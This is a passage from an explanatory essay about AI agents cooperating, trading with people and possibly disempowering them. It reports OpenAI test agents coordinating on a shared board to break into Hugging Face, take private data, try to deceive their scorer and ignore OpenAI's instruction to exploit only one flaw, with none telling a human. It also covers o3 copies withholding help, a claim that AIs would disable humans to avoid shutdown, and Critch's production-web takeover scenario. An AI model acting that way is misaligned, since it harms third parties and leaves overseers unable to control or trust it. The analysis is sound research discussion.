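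The attack on Hugging Face had different leaders. The founder had noticed a restricted dataset there that might contain useful records and asked whether anyone had access. Another agent took up the search, got access on 10 July and found a way to extract private data early the next morning. Others repeated what it had done, one set up a place on the board to organise the work, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack. Several agents coordinated it and assigned others to different parts. The earlier main coordinator sent a few assignments but seems to have lost interest when the attack did not help with its own plan.

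More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent classify the reasons given by 100 of the agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers did not check the classifications closely.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
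| Solutions or other agents' records from private data | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of these agents apparently joined hoping to find something useful for their own tasks, and only a quarter mentioned an assignment or division of labour. On the board in general, though, agents often shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents using others' work without contributing.

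Some agents risked failing their own task so that others could learn from an experiment. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. One recruit promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the scorer would fail it anyway and that the results would help hundreds of others. The recruit appears to have gone ahead. Many of these agents already expected to fail, so they often risked less than it seems. An agent that had invented one kind of experiment withdrew from its own attempt minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its task too high.

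Few agents declined to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another continued but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered the plan manipulative, and the agent that proposed it dropped the idea. Many others acknowledged that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

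No agent told a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the board and treated the other agents as the proper authority. This may be the incident's closest example of agents preferring to deal with machines over people, although they had the board at hand and no obvious way to reach a person.

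### Rules the agents made for themselves

The agents developed rules for sharing work. An agent could own a piece of infrastructure, ask others to hold off on changing it, or veto a plan. In one case, an owner stopped responding and the file it was responsible for disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections, and replaced the file. The owner later thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, took their silence as consent, and went ahead.

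The agents also invented inboxes at least twice. The first inbox got no messages. Another agent, which had apparently not seen it, set up its own because the board had become too crowded, and others copied the idea. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published the keys needed to check their signatures. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

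Human organisations use the same devices, none of which depends on reading another agent's source code. The messages were in abbreviated English, so people could in principle have followed them, but Wijk and colleagues found them hard to interpret without a lot of context. A group of agents can therefore be hard for outsiders to follow even when its members use a human language and nobody is trying to hide anything.

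### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face was a third party harmed by the agents' cooperation, apparently as a side effect. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write the company's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Critch expected bystanders to suffer because agents would be too busy reasoning about each other to think about anyone else. In this case, many agents did think about Hugging Face, but this rarely changed what they did.

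OpenAI, the agents' principal, also lost control. It had instructed the agents to exploit only the specified flaw, and they helped each other ignore that instruction. Of the three kinds of exclusion, this was a loss of control over decisions, which goes further than the four-step argument does. The loss was temporary. Most of the agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, but agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that.

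Better supervision might have prevented much of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to a heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, agents sold to the public would find it harder to do the same, though OpenAI is judging its own safeguards.

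### Copies and separate parties

The agents on the board might be better described as a single system dividing up its work, since most were copies of one model and all belonged to one company. They differed in their tasks, memories and remaining budgets, and they argued, apologised and voiced worries about impostors. But a firm's employees do all this too, and we normally count the firm as one party when it buys something.

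The key factor in trade is whether one agent can gain at another's expense. The supermarket's agent and the cart maker's agent would seek different prices even if they were exact copies of the same model, because they have different principals. The same was true in *Project Deal*, where every agent was a version of Claude. On OpenAI's board, by contrast, an agent that passed its task took nothing from the others. Agents lost little by sharing a discovery, and a general way to deceive the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task. Apart from the sacrifices, the agents seldom had to choose between their own interests and the group's.

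The incident is therefore weak evidence that agents with opposed interests would trust each other, but better evidence about agents that one firm uses to check one another. Copies are likely to make similar mistakes and have similar scruples, and none of these 1,200 agents reported the others. A group of models from several developers might have included one that reported the others, though the GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which came from the same developer, did not.

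Training may also explain some of the cooperation. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The inquiry did not cover whether this training caused the behaviour. If it did, the agents' readiness to help each other resulted partly from their developer's choices, and other developers could train their agents differently.

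### Withholding help that costs nothing

Copies of one model can also fail to cooperate when they are instructed to and would lose nothing by it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of the same model in a simulated company for 20 rounds. The agents held 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces. A public directory listed who held what. Agents could send as many requests and pieces as they liked, and they kept a copy of anything they sent.

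An agent earned $10,000 for each completed task it submitted. Sending a piece to another agent did not change the sender's earnings. Every agent had instructions to maximise total revenue and to cooperate.

The best strategy is simply to ask for everything you need, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. An agent takes two rounds to finish a pair of tasks, so ten agents can complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A fixed program that followed this strategy completed 204.

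Yadav and colleagues ran two more versions to find out why the models fell short. In one, the system made all the requests automatically, and the agents only had to answer them and submit their tasks. In the other, the system answered every request automatically, so no agent could withhold anything. The table shows the tasks completed as a percentage of the 204 that the fixed program completed.

| Model | Agents do everything | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
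|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 could clearly do the work, since it reached 95% when the system answered requests on its behalf, but it did badly when its copies had to help each other. Yadav and colleagues also searched the agents' private notes from each round. About 39% of o3's notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, while none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's did. Although the agents had nothing to bargain for, one o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

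Yadav and colleagues count o3-mini among the models that withhold help, but its results are harder to interpret. It answered about 95% of requests when the agents wrote the requests themselves, and almost none of its notes mentioned withholding. When the system sent the requests, o3-mini also submitted far fewer of the tasks it could have finished, so it may have struggled with the number of automatic messages rather than withheld help.

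Across all eight models, general ability had no clear relationship with the number of tasks completed (a correlation of 0.16), although the paper's title suggests that stronger models cooperate less, and o3 did worse than the weaker o3-mini. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

Small changes helped some models a lot. Paying the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. Spelling out the best strategy in the instructions nearly doubled GPT-5-mini's output, from 79 to 157. Hiding what the other agents earned helped some models, possibly because it made the task seem less like a contest, but Claude Sonnet 4 did somewhat worse.

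Larger groups were harder to manage. With 20 agents instead of ten, the fixed program completed twice as many tasks, but DeepSeek-R1 completed no more than before. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 293 tasks, up from 161 but well short of the possible 400.

### When talking made things worse

Agents that are willing to cooperate can also block each other by thinking alike. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with a puzzle the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the fork on the right and waits for the one on the left, nobody can eat, a situation computer scientists call a deadlock.

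A language-model agent played each philosopher, and all of them moved at the same time. Letting the agents send their neighbours short messages seems to have made one model deadlock more often and made little difference to the other two. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents deadlocked in five of 20 games (25%) when they couldn't talk and in 13 of 20 (65%) when they could. Over the same number of games, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 11 deadlocks to 12, and Grok 4.1 from 14 to 12.

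Each message arrived one turn late, after the sender had already moved, and GPT-5.2 agents did what they had announced only 29% of the time.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute the deadlocks mainly to the agents' similar reasoning. In one game with three philosophers, every GPT-5.2 agent decided to follow a consistent order and take the right fork first, which is sensible only if the others don't all do the same. Groups of three GPT-5.2 agents deadlocked in 95% of games without messages. When agents moved one at a time and could see what the others had done, GPT-5.2 never deadlocked without messages. Claude Opus 4.5 still did in 60% of games, mostly because its agents waited too much.

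Tennenholtz's programs could cooperate easily because they were similar, and in the prisoner's dilemma both players do well by making the same move. With the forks, the agents need to make different moves. Two copies can predict each other perfectly and still block each other if neither has a reason to be the one that gives way.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried several well-known remedies from computing on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked in 90% of games. Adding one paragraph of instructions that told the philosophers to pick up their forks in different orders eliminated the deadlocks. Telling them to randomise their timing also worked, but they ate much less. One round of messages before each move wasn't enough. Several rounds nearly eliminated deadlocks but required four to five times as many calls to the model.

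Stronger models may coordinate better, but the evidence is mixed. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), a small open model, Qwen3-14B, deadlocked in 87 to 90% of games both before and after extra training by trial and error. Four commercial models stayed below 54%, but so did Mistral-Small, an open model not much larger than Qwen3-14B.

### Why some groups cooperated and others did not

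The agents on the board and in both experiments were mostly or entirely copies of one model, and each group worked for a single company or research team. So neither similarity nor the number of principals can explain why only some groups cooperated. None of these cases shows how large groups of agents would behave if they belonged to rival firms, which is the situation that matters most for trade.

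Incentives probably explain part of the difference. On the board, an agent could expect to benefit if the group found a way to deceive the scorer. In Yadav and colleagues' simulation, an agent gained nothing by sharing, and a bonus worth a tenth of a task was enough to change o3's behaviour. Cooperation can fail even when agents' goals aren't opposed. Agents with opposed goals can also sometimes cooperate, as when two sellers' pricing programs keep prices high without exchanging messages.

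The groups also differed in how much time they had and how they communicated. Some agents on the board ran for days and could read what others had written hours before, so they had time to notice that they were duplicating work and reassign it. The philosophers had at most 30 turns and saw only their neighbours' latest messages. Extra time also helped o3 in the simulated company, where it completed 17% of the possible tasks in 20 rounds but about a quarter in 30.

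The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also newer and probably stronger than any in the two experiments, but we can't separate the effect of strength from that of training, incentives or time using this incident. The incident was also selected for study because the agents' cooperation had done damage, whereas the results of the experiments include every run, even the failures. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 took part in the board. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, even these agents fell short of their main aims and never managed to swap in an easier target program or erase the evidence they thought would disqualify them.

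Neither experiment put a person in the group, and nobody at OpenAI took part in the board, so these cases can't show whether the agents would have cooperated less with humans. Yadav and colleagues' simulation could test this fairly easily. The researchers could replace one of the ten agents with a person, with or without telling the others, and count how often the agents answered her requests. Because the simulation runs in rounds, her slower pace need not affect the result.

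## Whether AI agents would still find it worth trading with people

A person who joined a group of agents would usually be slower than they are and worse at most tasks. The standard reason to expect agents to trade with her anyway is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade, even if one is better at everything, as long as they differ in how much of one good each must give up to produce another.

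The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, illustrates this with two countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. The more productive country needs 26 hours of work without trade and 25 with it. The less productive one needs 50 hours without trade and 45 with it. Both gain, but the more productive country saves only one hour in 26, and arranging the trade could easily take more work than that.

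### An agent that hires an inspector

Suppose that in an hour the supermarket chain's agent can produce 100 sales analyses or inspect 50 carts from photographs, while a person can produce one analysis or inspect 5 carts. The agent gives up 2 analyses for each cart it inspects, while the person gives up only 0.2.

If the person spends an hour inspecting five carts for the agent, she gives up one analysis. She saves the agent six minutes, enough for ten analyses. The joint gain is

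5 × (2 − 0.2) = 9 analyses.

Any exchange rate between 0.2 and 2 analyses per inspection leaves both better off. At a rate of 1, she receives five analyses for an hour in which she could have made one, and the agent gives up five and gains ten.

This calculation leaves out the time the agent spends on the deal. The agent can produce nine analyses, equal to the whole joint gain, in 5.4 minutes. If it spends longer than that explaining the task, answering questions and checking the results, the deal produces a joint loss, and no price makes it worthwhile for both. Spending three minutes would reduce the joint gain from nine analyses to four.

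Now make the agent ten times faster at both tasks. An inspection still costs it 2 analyses, so comparative advantage is the same and the joint gain is still nine. But the agent can now produce nine analyses in about 32 seconds. Three minutes of dealing would cost it 50. In general, trade is worthwhile only if

dealing time < *n* × (*a* − *b*) / *r*,

where *n* is the number of inspections, *a* and *b* are what each inspection costs the agent and the person in analyses, and *r* is the number of analyses the agent makes per hour. Doubling the agent's speed halves the time it can afford to spend on the deal.

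### Waiting, delegating and owning

Most of the time in a deal with a person is spent waiting, though, and an agent can do other work while it waits, as Walmart's chatbot could while suppliers decided. Only the time an agent spends writing, reading and checking counts towards the 32 seconds, and a faster agent would probably do much of that faster too. Delay is still a problem when the chain needs its carts tomorrow.

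An agent can also spread the time it spends dealing with a person over a longer job. If it explains the task once and hires her for a 40-hour week, the joint gain is 360 analyses, and even the faster agent can spend almost 22 minutes dealing with her before that gain is gone. Checking takes longer the more work she does, but explaining doesn't, so the time spent on dealing is a bigger obstacle to small one-off jobs than to steady employment.

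People can use their own agents to trade. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to take over much of the searching, quoting and scheduling, even where skilled people still do the work. Someone with a broken sink could have an agent diagnose the fault, order the parts and book a plumber. The plumber's agent could answer in seconds, so hiring him might take less effort than it does today.

Delegation can also make agreement harder. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that people often gain by choosing a negotiator who is less eager to agree than they are. Human negotiators have their own motives, but an owner could in theory give an AI whatever preferences suit her. If both sides choose stubborn agents, they may lose deals that would have helped both.

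People may also sell their judgement of agents' work. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2025 model by Zhong in which several workers handle a decision in turn, and each may correct an error or introduce one. The best order depends on the ratio

chance of correcting an error / chance of adding a new one,

and whoever has the highest ratio should go last. Hadfield and Koh think that person is likely to be human at present, but see nothing inevitable about it. Better models could move people to an earlier step or out of the process.

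A person can also offer something other than her work. She may own a field where the chain wants to build a warehouse, or hold a licence it needs. If a lease would make the two sides better off by the value of 100,000 analyses, it would be worth making even if the faster agent had to spend nearly 100 hours arranging it. This helps only people who own such things, and only while the law requires the agent to get their consent.

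### A model in which trade stops

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, reach a bleaker result using a model without dealing costs. Each participant, human or AI, repeatedly divides its money between buying from others and producing for itself. A dollar spent with a given seller always brings the same benefit. The total amount of money is fixed, so a participant that spends a dollar on others can use it again only if the dollar comes back through someone buying from that participant.

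With two participants, buying from the other is better for you than spending on yourself only if it more than doubles the benefit you get from each dollar. Suppose the other participant spends all its money with you. If you spend only on yourself, you end up holding all the money and get a benefit of *a* from each dollar. If you spend all your money with the other, the money goes back and forth, so you hold half of it on average and get a benefit of *b* from each dollar. Buying from the other is therefore better only if *b*/2 is greater than *a*.

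Cai and colleagues then consider a case with two powerful AIs and two less capable humans, where every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI than from either human. In every equilibrium, the AIs buy nothing from the humans, because each AI does better by spending the money on itself. The humans buy nothing from the AIs either, because they would never earn that money back. They trade with each other just as they would if the AIs did not exist.

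This result depends heavily on what the model leaves out. Each seller has one all-purpose product with a fixed benefit per dollar, so a person can't attract an AI buyer by specialising in inspections or lowering her price. Comparative advantage works through those two adjustments. Cai and colleagues leave different types of product to future work.

The AIs in the model also spend money for their own benefit, whereas today's agents earn it for human principals, who spend much of it on things other people sell. But trade could still fail as it does in the model, where people want what AIs produce but can't buy it because they have nothing the AIs want in return.

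### The comparison with ants

People who doubt that powerful AIs would trade with humanity sometimes say that "we don't trade with ants". Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this saying gets the reason wrong, because ants could do useful work such as cleaning the insides of pipes or chasing other insects off crops. She estimates that food for a million ants would cost about $3 a day and guesses that $5 would be enough to draw them away from foraging, while light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour in the US. From how fast one species strips a carcass, she infers that a colony could carry off about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria.

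Grace argues that we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. Even a very limited language would allow some trade. For example, both sides would gain if people could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the house. AIs can already talk to people, so they don't face this language barrier.

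Grace concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us. Ants can do many things that humans can't, but AIs may become able to do everything that humans can. She doesn't think this must happen as soon as AIs become very powerful, so people might keep some niche uses for a while.

Being able to communicate doesn't always lead to trade, however. People can give a dog fairly complex instructions, and the dog learns that it gets a biscuit for obeying. But the owner sets the reward, keeps whatever the dog earns, and can breed more obedient dogs. A stronger party can also replace the weaker one with a tool. If a small robot could clean pipes for less than the price of the ants' food, nobody would hire the ants, even if they could talk. Partners have to be reliable, too. If one colony in a hundred took its payment in honey and then chewed through the wiring,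 the repairs could cost more than the other colonies saved.

These objections fit the earlier comparison between the value of trading with someone and the difficulty of dealing with them. Ants are so hard to deal with that the value of their work doesn't matter. People are easy enough to deal with now, but cheaper machines could reduce the value of people's work, and a faster agent could get more done in the time it spends talking to them. Grace removes one reason to expect no trade, but whether trade continues depends on how useful people remain.

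### When taking pays more than trading

In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If she makes a video and sells it to the AI for two hamburgers, she gets two hamburgers for the energy of one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Comparative advantage only compares trading with leaving each other alone, and omits the possibility that one party could take what it wants.

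Trade therefore saves the AI 10 joules. But if it took the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos.

Yudkowsky similarly argues that AIs with the whole solar system to use would not necessarily leave the Earth its sunlight just because the amount is small. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, the same share as $77 of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it.

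Selling him a biscuit for $77 wouldn't work either, even if it were worth that much to him, because he can buy biscuits elsewhere for less. Similarly, people could get their sunlight through trade only if they produced more from it, by the AIs' standards, than the AIs could. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they did.

This argument is about AIs that are far more powerful than people, don't care about them and can't be restrained by law. The owner of a purchasing agent that stole carts today would end up in court. Theft also ends any future trade with the victim and gives other partners a reason to stay away. These deterrents don't always work, though. The OpenAI agents that took Hugging Face's private data offered nothing in return.

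### Wages when agents can do every job

Even if people's property is safe and trading with them costs nothing, a person may earn too little to live on. Lewis (2026), in *AI Job Loss and the Limits of Comparative Advantage*, says that comparative advantage has been used for two centuries to answer fears of automation. The economics writer Noah Smith has used it to argue that people will still find work in an age of AI. A reply to him, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, objects that economic models rest on simplifying assumptions that may not hold once AI is everywhere.

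The optimistic argument is that AI agents would still find it worth trading with people because computing power is limited. Econlib, an economics website, gives the example of a radiologist whose work includes judgements that depend on a lot of context. Even if AI could make those judgements, the same computing power could be used to diagnose thousands of other scans, so it makes sense to leave the judgements to the radiologist and pay her for them.

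The cart inspector example shows how much this argument depends on the price of computing. An hour of her work saves six minutes of an agent's time, so an employer will pay her at most a tenth of what it costs to run an agent for an hour. If the agent were ten times faster, the employer would pay her at most a hundredth of that hourly cost.

| Cost of an agent for one hour | Inspector's highest possible hourly wage | The same, with an agent ten times faster |
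|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| $300 | $30 | $3 |
| $3,000 | $300 | $30 |

If businesses want far more analyses than the available agents can produce, an hour of agent time will be expensive and the inspector can earn a good wage. Faster agents need not lower her wage. As long as each analysis sells for the same price, an agent that produces ten times as many will cost about ten times as much to hire, and her highest possible wage stays the same. But developers can copy software, and firms can build more chips. If they do so until an agent costs little more than its hardware and electricity, the inspector's wage could fall to cents.

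Her wage would not fall if measured in analyses. Whatever an agent costs, an hour of inspections is worth up to ten analyses, and she could make only one herself in that time. But she becomes poor if AI makes analyses very cheap but not food and housing, which need land and energy that AI may also use. Yudkowsky compares this with horses after cars arrived, which could still pull carts but weren't guaranteed to earn enough to pay for their hay.

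The disagreement is therefore mostly about supply and demand. Optimists assume demand for AI's work will keep outrunning the supply of computing power, and that people will still be able to afford what they need to live. Sceptics assume supply will catch up and machines will bid against people for land and energy. Both could be right at different times, since a shortage of chips might hold wages up for years and then end. The calculation also assumes that employers don't care who does the work. If some customers insist on a human nurse or musician, those jobs could pay well even when an agent could do them for almost nothing.

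Comparative advantage also doesn't determine how the gains are divided, as Econlib acknowledges. The price of an inspection can be anywhere from 0.2 to 2 analyses, and an inspector with only one possible employer may have to accept close to 0.2. Hadfield and Koh give a reason why there might be fewer employers. Firms usually stop growing partly because people are hard to coordinate, and agents may be much easier to coordinate. In a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, falling coordination costs cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries.

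*On comparative advantage and AGI* asks how people who own no capital would survive if AI outcompeted their labour. Taxes or shares in the firms that own the agents could support them, but someone would have to decide to provide that support, because trade alone doesn't guarantee it.

### Registration, records and liability

People can trade with strangers partly because they can identify them and take them to court. Governments had to build the systems that make this possible. Hadfield and Koh point out that the Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its subjects as early as the fourth century BC, partly to tax them, and that firms today must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts. AI agents have no such system. New payment standards can record who authorised a purchase, but an inspector hired by an AI agent also needs to know whom to sue if she isn't paid.

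Lawmakers could require every agent to be registered to a person or company that is legally responsible for what it does. Hadfield and Koh think this would be difficult because the law seldom holds people responsible for things they couldn't foresee or control. It also normally limits a principal's liability to acts within the authority the agent had or appeared to have. If an owner tells her agent only to "go make $1 million", it is hard to say what she has authorised.

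Alternatively, the law could treat an agent as it treats a corporation, which can sue and be sued in its own name. The agent would then need assets of its own that a court could seize, since otherwise anyone who won damages against it could not collect them.

Records of how agents have behaved could make lawsuits less necessary, but Hadfield and Koh warn that longer records are not always better. Customers may mostly choose a few agents with long, favourable records. Agents might also erase or falsify their records. In a 2025 model by Pei, where players can manipulate their records, cooperation always breaks down if players stay in the market for a very long time, but can sometimes survive if they stay for a moderate time. Software that runs indefinitely could therefore be harder to hold to its promises than a person with a 40-year career.

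Hadfield and Koh also consider licensing agents that work in fields such as law and finance, as human professionals are licensed, and restricting agents to approved platforms. They offer these as questions for economists to study, and there is no evidence yet on how well any of them would work. Such rules might help people more than they help other agents. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may work better with each other because they can better monitor a partner that acts at superhuman speed. People can't monitor a partner at that speed, so they have more need of a register and a court.

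### Letting AIs make contracts

The corporate model would matter more if some AIs pursued goals that no person had given them. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that people and such AIs would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma. People would have reason to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals conflicted with theirs, and the AI would have reason to disable them first, although conflict could be disastrous for both.

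Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI could then sell its work and rely on being paid, and people could hold it to what it had agreed to do. If they fought, both sides would lose a stream of small gains from trade. Salib and Goldstein base their case on human safety, not AI welfare. They think that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little to prevent conflict.

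The same arithmetic as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows when this could work. Suppose trade is worth *g* to the AI in each round, another round follows with probability *p*, and a successful attack would be worth *T* in total. The AI does better by trading if

*g* / (1 − *p*) > *T*.

If *p* is 0.99, each round of trade must be worth more than 1% of what the AI could gain by attacking. An AI that depends on people to build its chips and run its power stations would easily meet that condition. But the joint gain from the inspector's hour never exceeds nine analyses, however fast the agent becomes, while a faster agent can do more with the land and energy she uses. Contract rights would therefore protect people best while AIs still need a lot from them.

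These rights could also leave people with a smaller share of the proceeds. An agent's earnings now go to its principal, but an AI that owned property could keep what it earned. If it worked faster than any person and never had to retire, it might eventually buy much of the land and capital that people could otherwise have traded.

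## From easier cooperation to human disempowerment: the production web and its critics

People could lose control of an economy run by AI agents even if those agents could never legally own anything. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. Most are versions of the production web, a step-by-step scenario based on his earlier warning about machines cooperating at people's expense.

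### How the production web grows

In the main version:

1. Competing technology companies sell software that analyses a firm's cash flow, workflows and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers let it direct their staff. Firms that don't automate fall behind.
2. The most automated firms answer offers sooner, handle more deals at once and find more inventive terms. They begin to trade with each other in materials, property, construction and utilities. Manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything join them, until the network needs nothing from firms outside it.
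3. Software and robots replace nearly all of the network's workers, who receive generous retirement packages. People can buy its products very cheaply.
4. The firms now make deals so fast that waiting for banks run by people wastes time, so they switch to purely digital currencies. Regulators lose the records they would have used to follow the money.
5. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. It is hard to sue the companies, because antitrust law looks at how consumers fare and consumers are getting cheap goods.
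6. People eventually agree that the firms are pursuing the wrong goals, but by then they depend on the factories, which are also well defended. The firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

In the production web scenario, easier cooperation between machines matters most when the firms start trading among themselves and when they stop using banks. The rest of the scenario depends on it less. For example, a firm could automate its management and replace its workers while still selling only to people. Boards stop checking deals partly because they can't keep up with them, much as reviewers at a software company approved more changes without comment once AI was writing most of the code.

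In this story, people first lose their role in making deals, then their control over decisions, and finally the proceeds. They are better off for much of it, which partly explains why they don't object sooner. Nothing like this network exists yet, and agents' estimated spending through the x402 payment protocol is tiny.

In one of Critch's variations on the story, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks keep up by automating, and governments demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and why. Some countries require less reporting, attract more of the firms and grow faster, so the stricter countries loosen their rules or lose influence. The story therefore doesn't depend on a currency that people can't follow.

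Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that reaches much the same result whoever carries out each part. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It hardly matters who walks in front. In the production web, competition to produce more keeps the companies and AI systems moving in the same direction. If he is right, repairing or shutting down one of them would achieve little, because others would take over its role.

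The fastest version reaches its last stage early in the second year. A company releases free bargaining software, and developers use it to build automated organisations that arrange deals between human firms for a commission. Within 60 days there are dozens. They win people over with free houses and favourable news coverage, and give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage opposition. Eventually, three of them cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid fighting each other, they agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, a deal that excludes people more completely than any other in Critch's stories.

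### The ascended economy

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander described a similar future five years earlier in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, and its chief executive wants a yacht. The company replaces all of them with software and robots, and each change raises its profits. Then an automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry materials between other automated firms. The economy would keep growing, but hardly any of the growth would benefit people.

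An example with two firms shows how such an economy could sustain itself. One firm makes mining robots out of steel, and the other uses the robots to produce steel. Suppose building a robot takes one tonne of steel, and each robot produces three tonnes before it wears out. The two firms can then triple the number of robots in each generation without selling anything to a person.

Alexander doubts that anyone would finance such a loop on purpose. The first companies had to sell to people, later ones sold to those companies, and every chain of ownership should still end with human shareholders. But a loop might form by accident, and he mentions two bidding programs that unintentionally pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million.

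Small errors might also add up along a chain of suppliers. Alexander gives no numbers, but suppose that each of a hundred firms meets 99% of the real needs of the one it supplies. The last firm's work would then match the needs of the people at the start of the chain by only

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

This assumes that the errors always compound and nobody corrects them. If people checked and fully corrected the work after every ten firms, the match would never fall below about 90%.

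Alexander himself did not expect this future. He thought a superintelligent AI would probably emerge from a laboratory before an entire economy could form around it.

### Why a loyal firm would stop serving its owners

Critch's post led to a long exchange in the comments with other AI safety researchers. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment (how closely an AI's behaviour matches what the people it works for want), thought the AI systems in the story failed in a familiar way. She wrote that the management software isn't aligned with its own users, so she didn't see why the story called for a new kind of technical research.

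She did name two problems specific to a world with many AIs. Loyal AIs with different principals might get stuck in a dilemma that leaves all of them worse off. They might also have to compete with disloyal AIs already in use, in which case developers couldn't adopt safety measures that made their systems much less capable.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked why the shareholders lose out. An automated firm that wanted to serve them could join the network, produce as efficiently as its rivals and still give them the profits. He also asked why its automated chief executive wouldn't warn the board, since the outcome would be a disaster by the machines' own standards too. The machines in the story secure electricity and new factories. Christiano argued that if they cared about their owners, they should put the same effort into securing food and oxygen for them.

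Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly, which keeps its decisions close to what the board wants. The board then finds that the meetings slow the company down and tells the software to act without them, even though the software may warn that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch added that a system that is very nearly aligned can still be dangerous, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

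The boards are in the same prisoner's dilemma as the chain and the cart maker, except that defecting means dropping the meetings instead of cheating. The software can therefore obey its board at every step and still contribute to an outcome that neither board wanted.

Christiano didn't accept that this software was nearly aligned. To him, a system that keeps its board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants was a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. He thought an owner should be able to let a loyal agent act quickly without supervision and still get her property back when she asks. But he also thought many users would be reasonably happy with software like Critch's, so commercial pressure might not produce anything safer. He and Critch therefore disagreed more about the cause of such an outcome than about whether it could happen.

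According to another commenter, the disagreement may depend on how much work the meetings take. If a small team can correct the software in a couple of days, the software was only slightly off, and the problem is that competition makes even that too long. If correcting it takes nearly as much human work as training it did, Christiano's description fits better.

Someone else questioned whether firms serve their shareholders even now. Firms try to raise their share price, which is a different goal. A shareholder can gain from a higher price and still lose overall if the company pollutes her town or ruins a competitor whose shares she also owns.

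### The cost of looking after people

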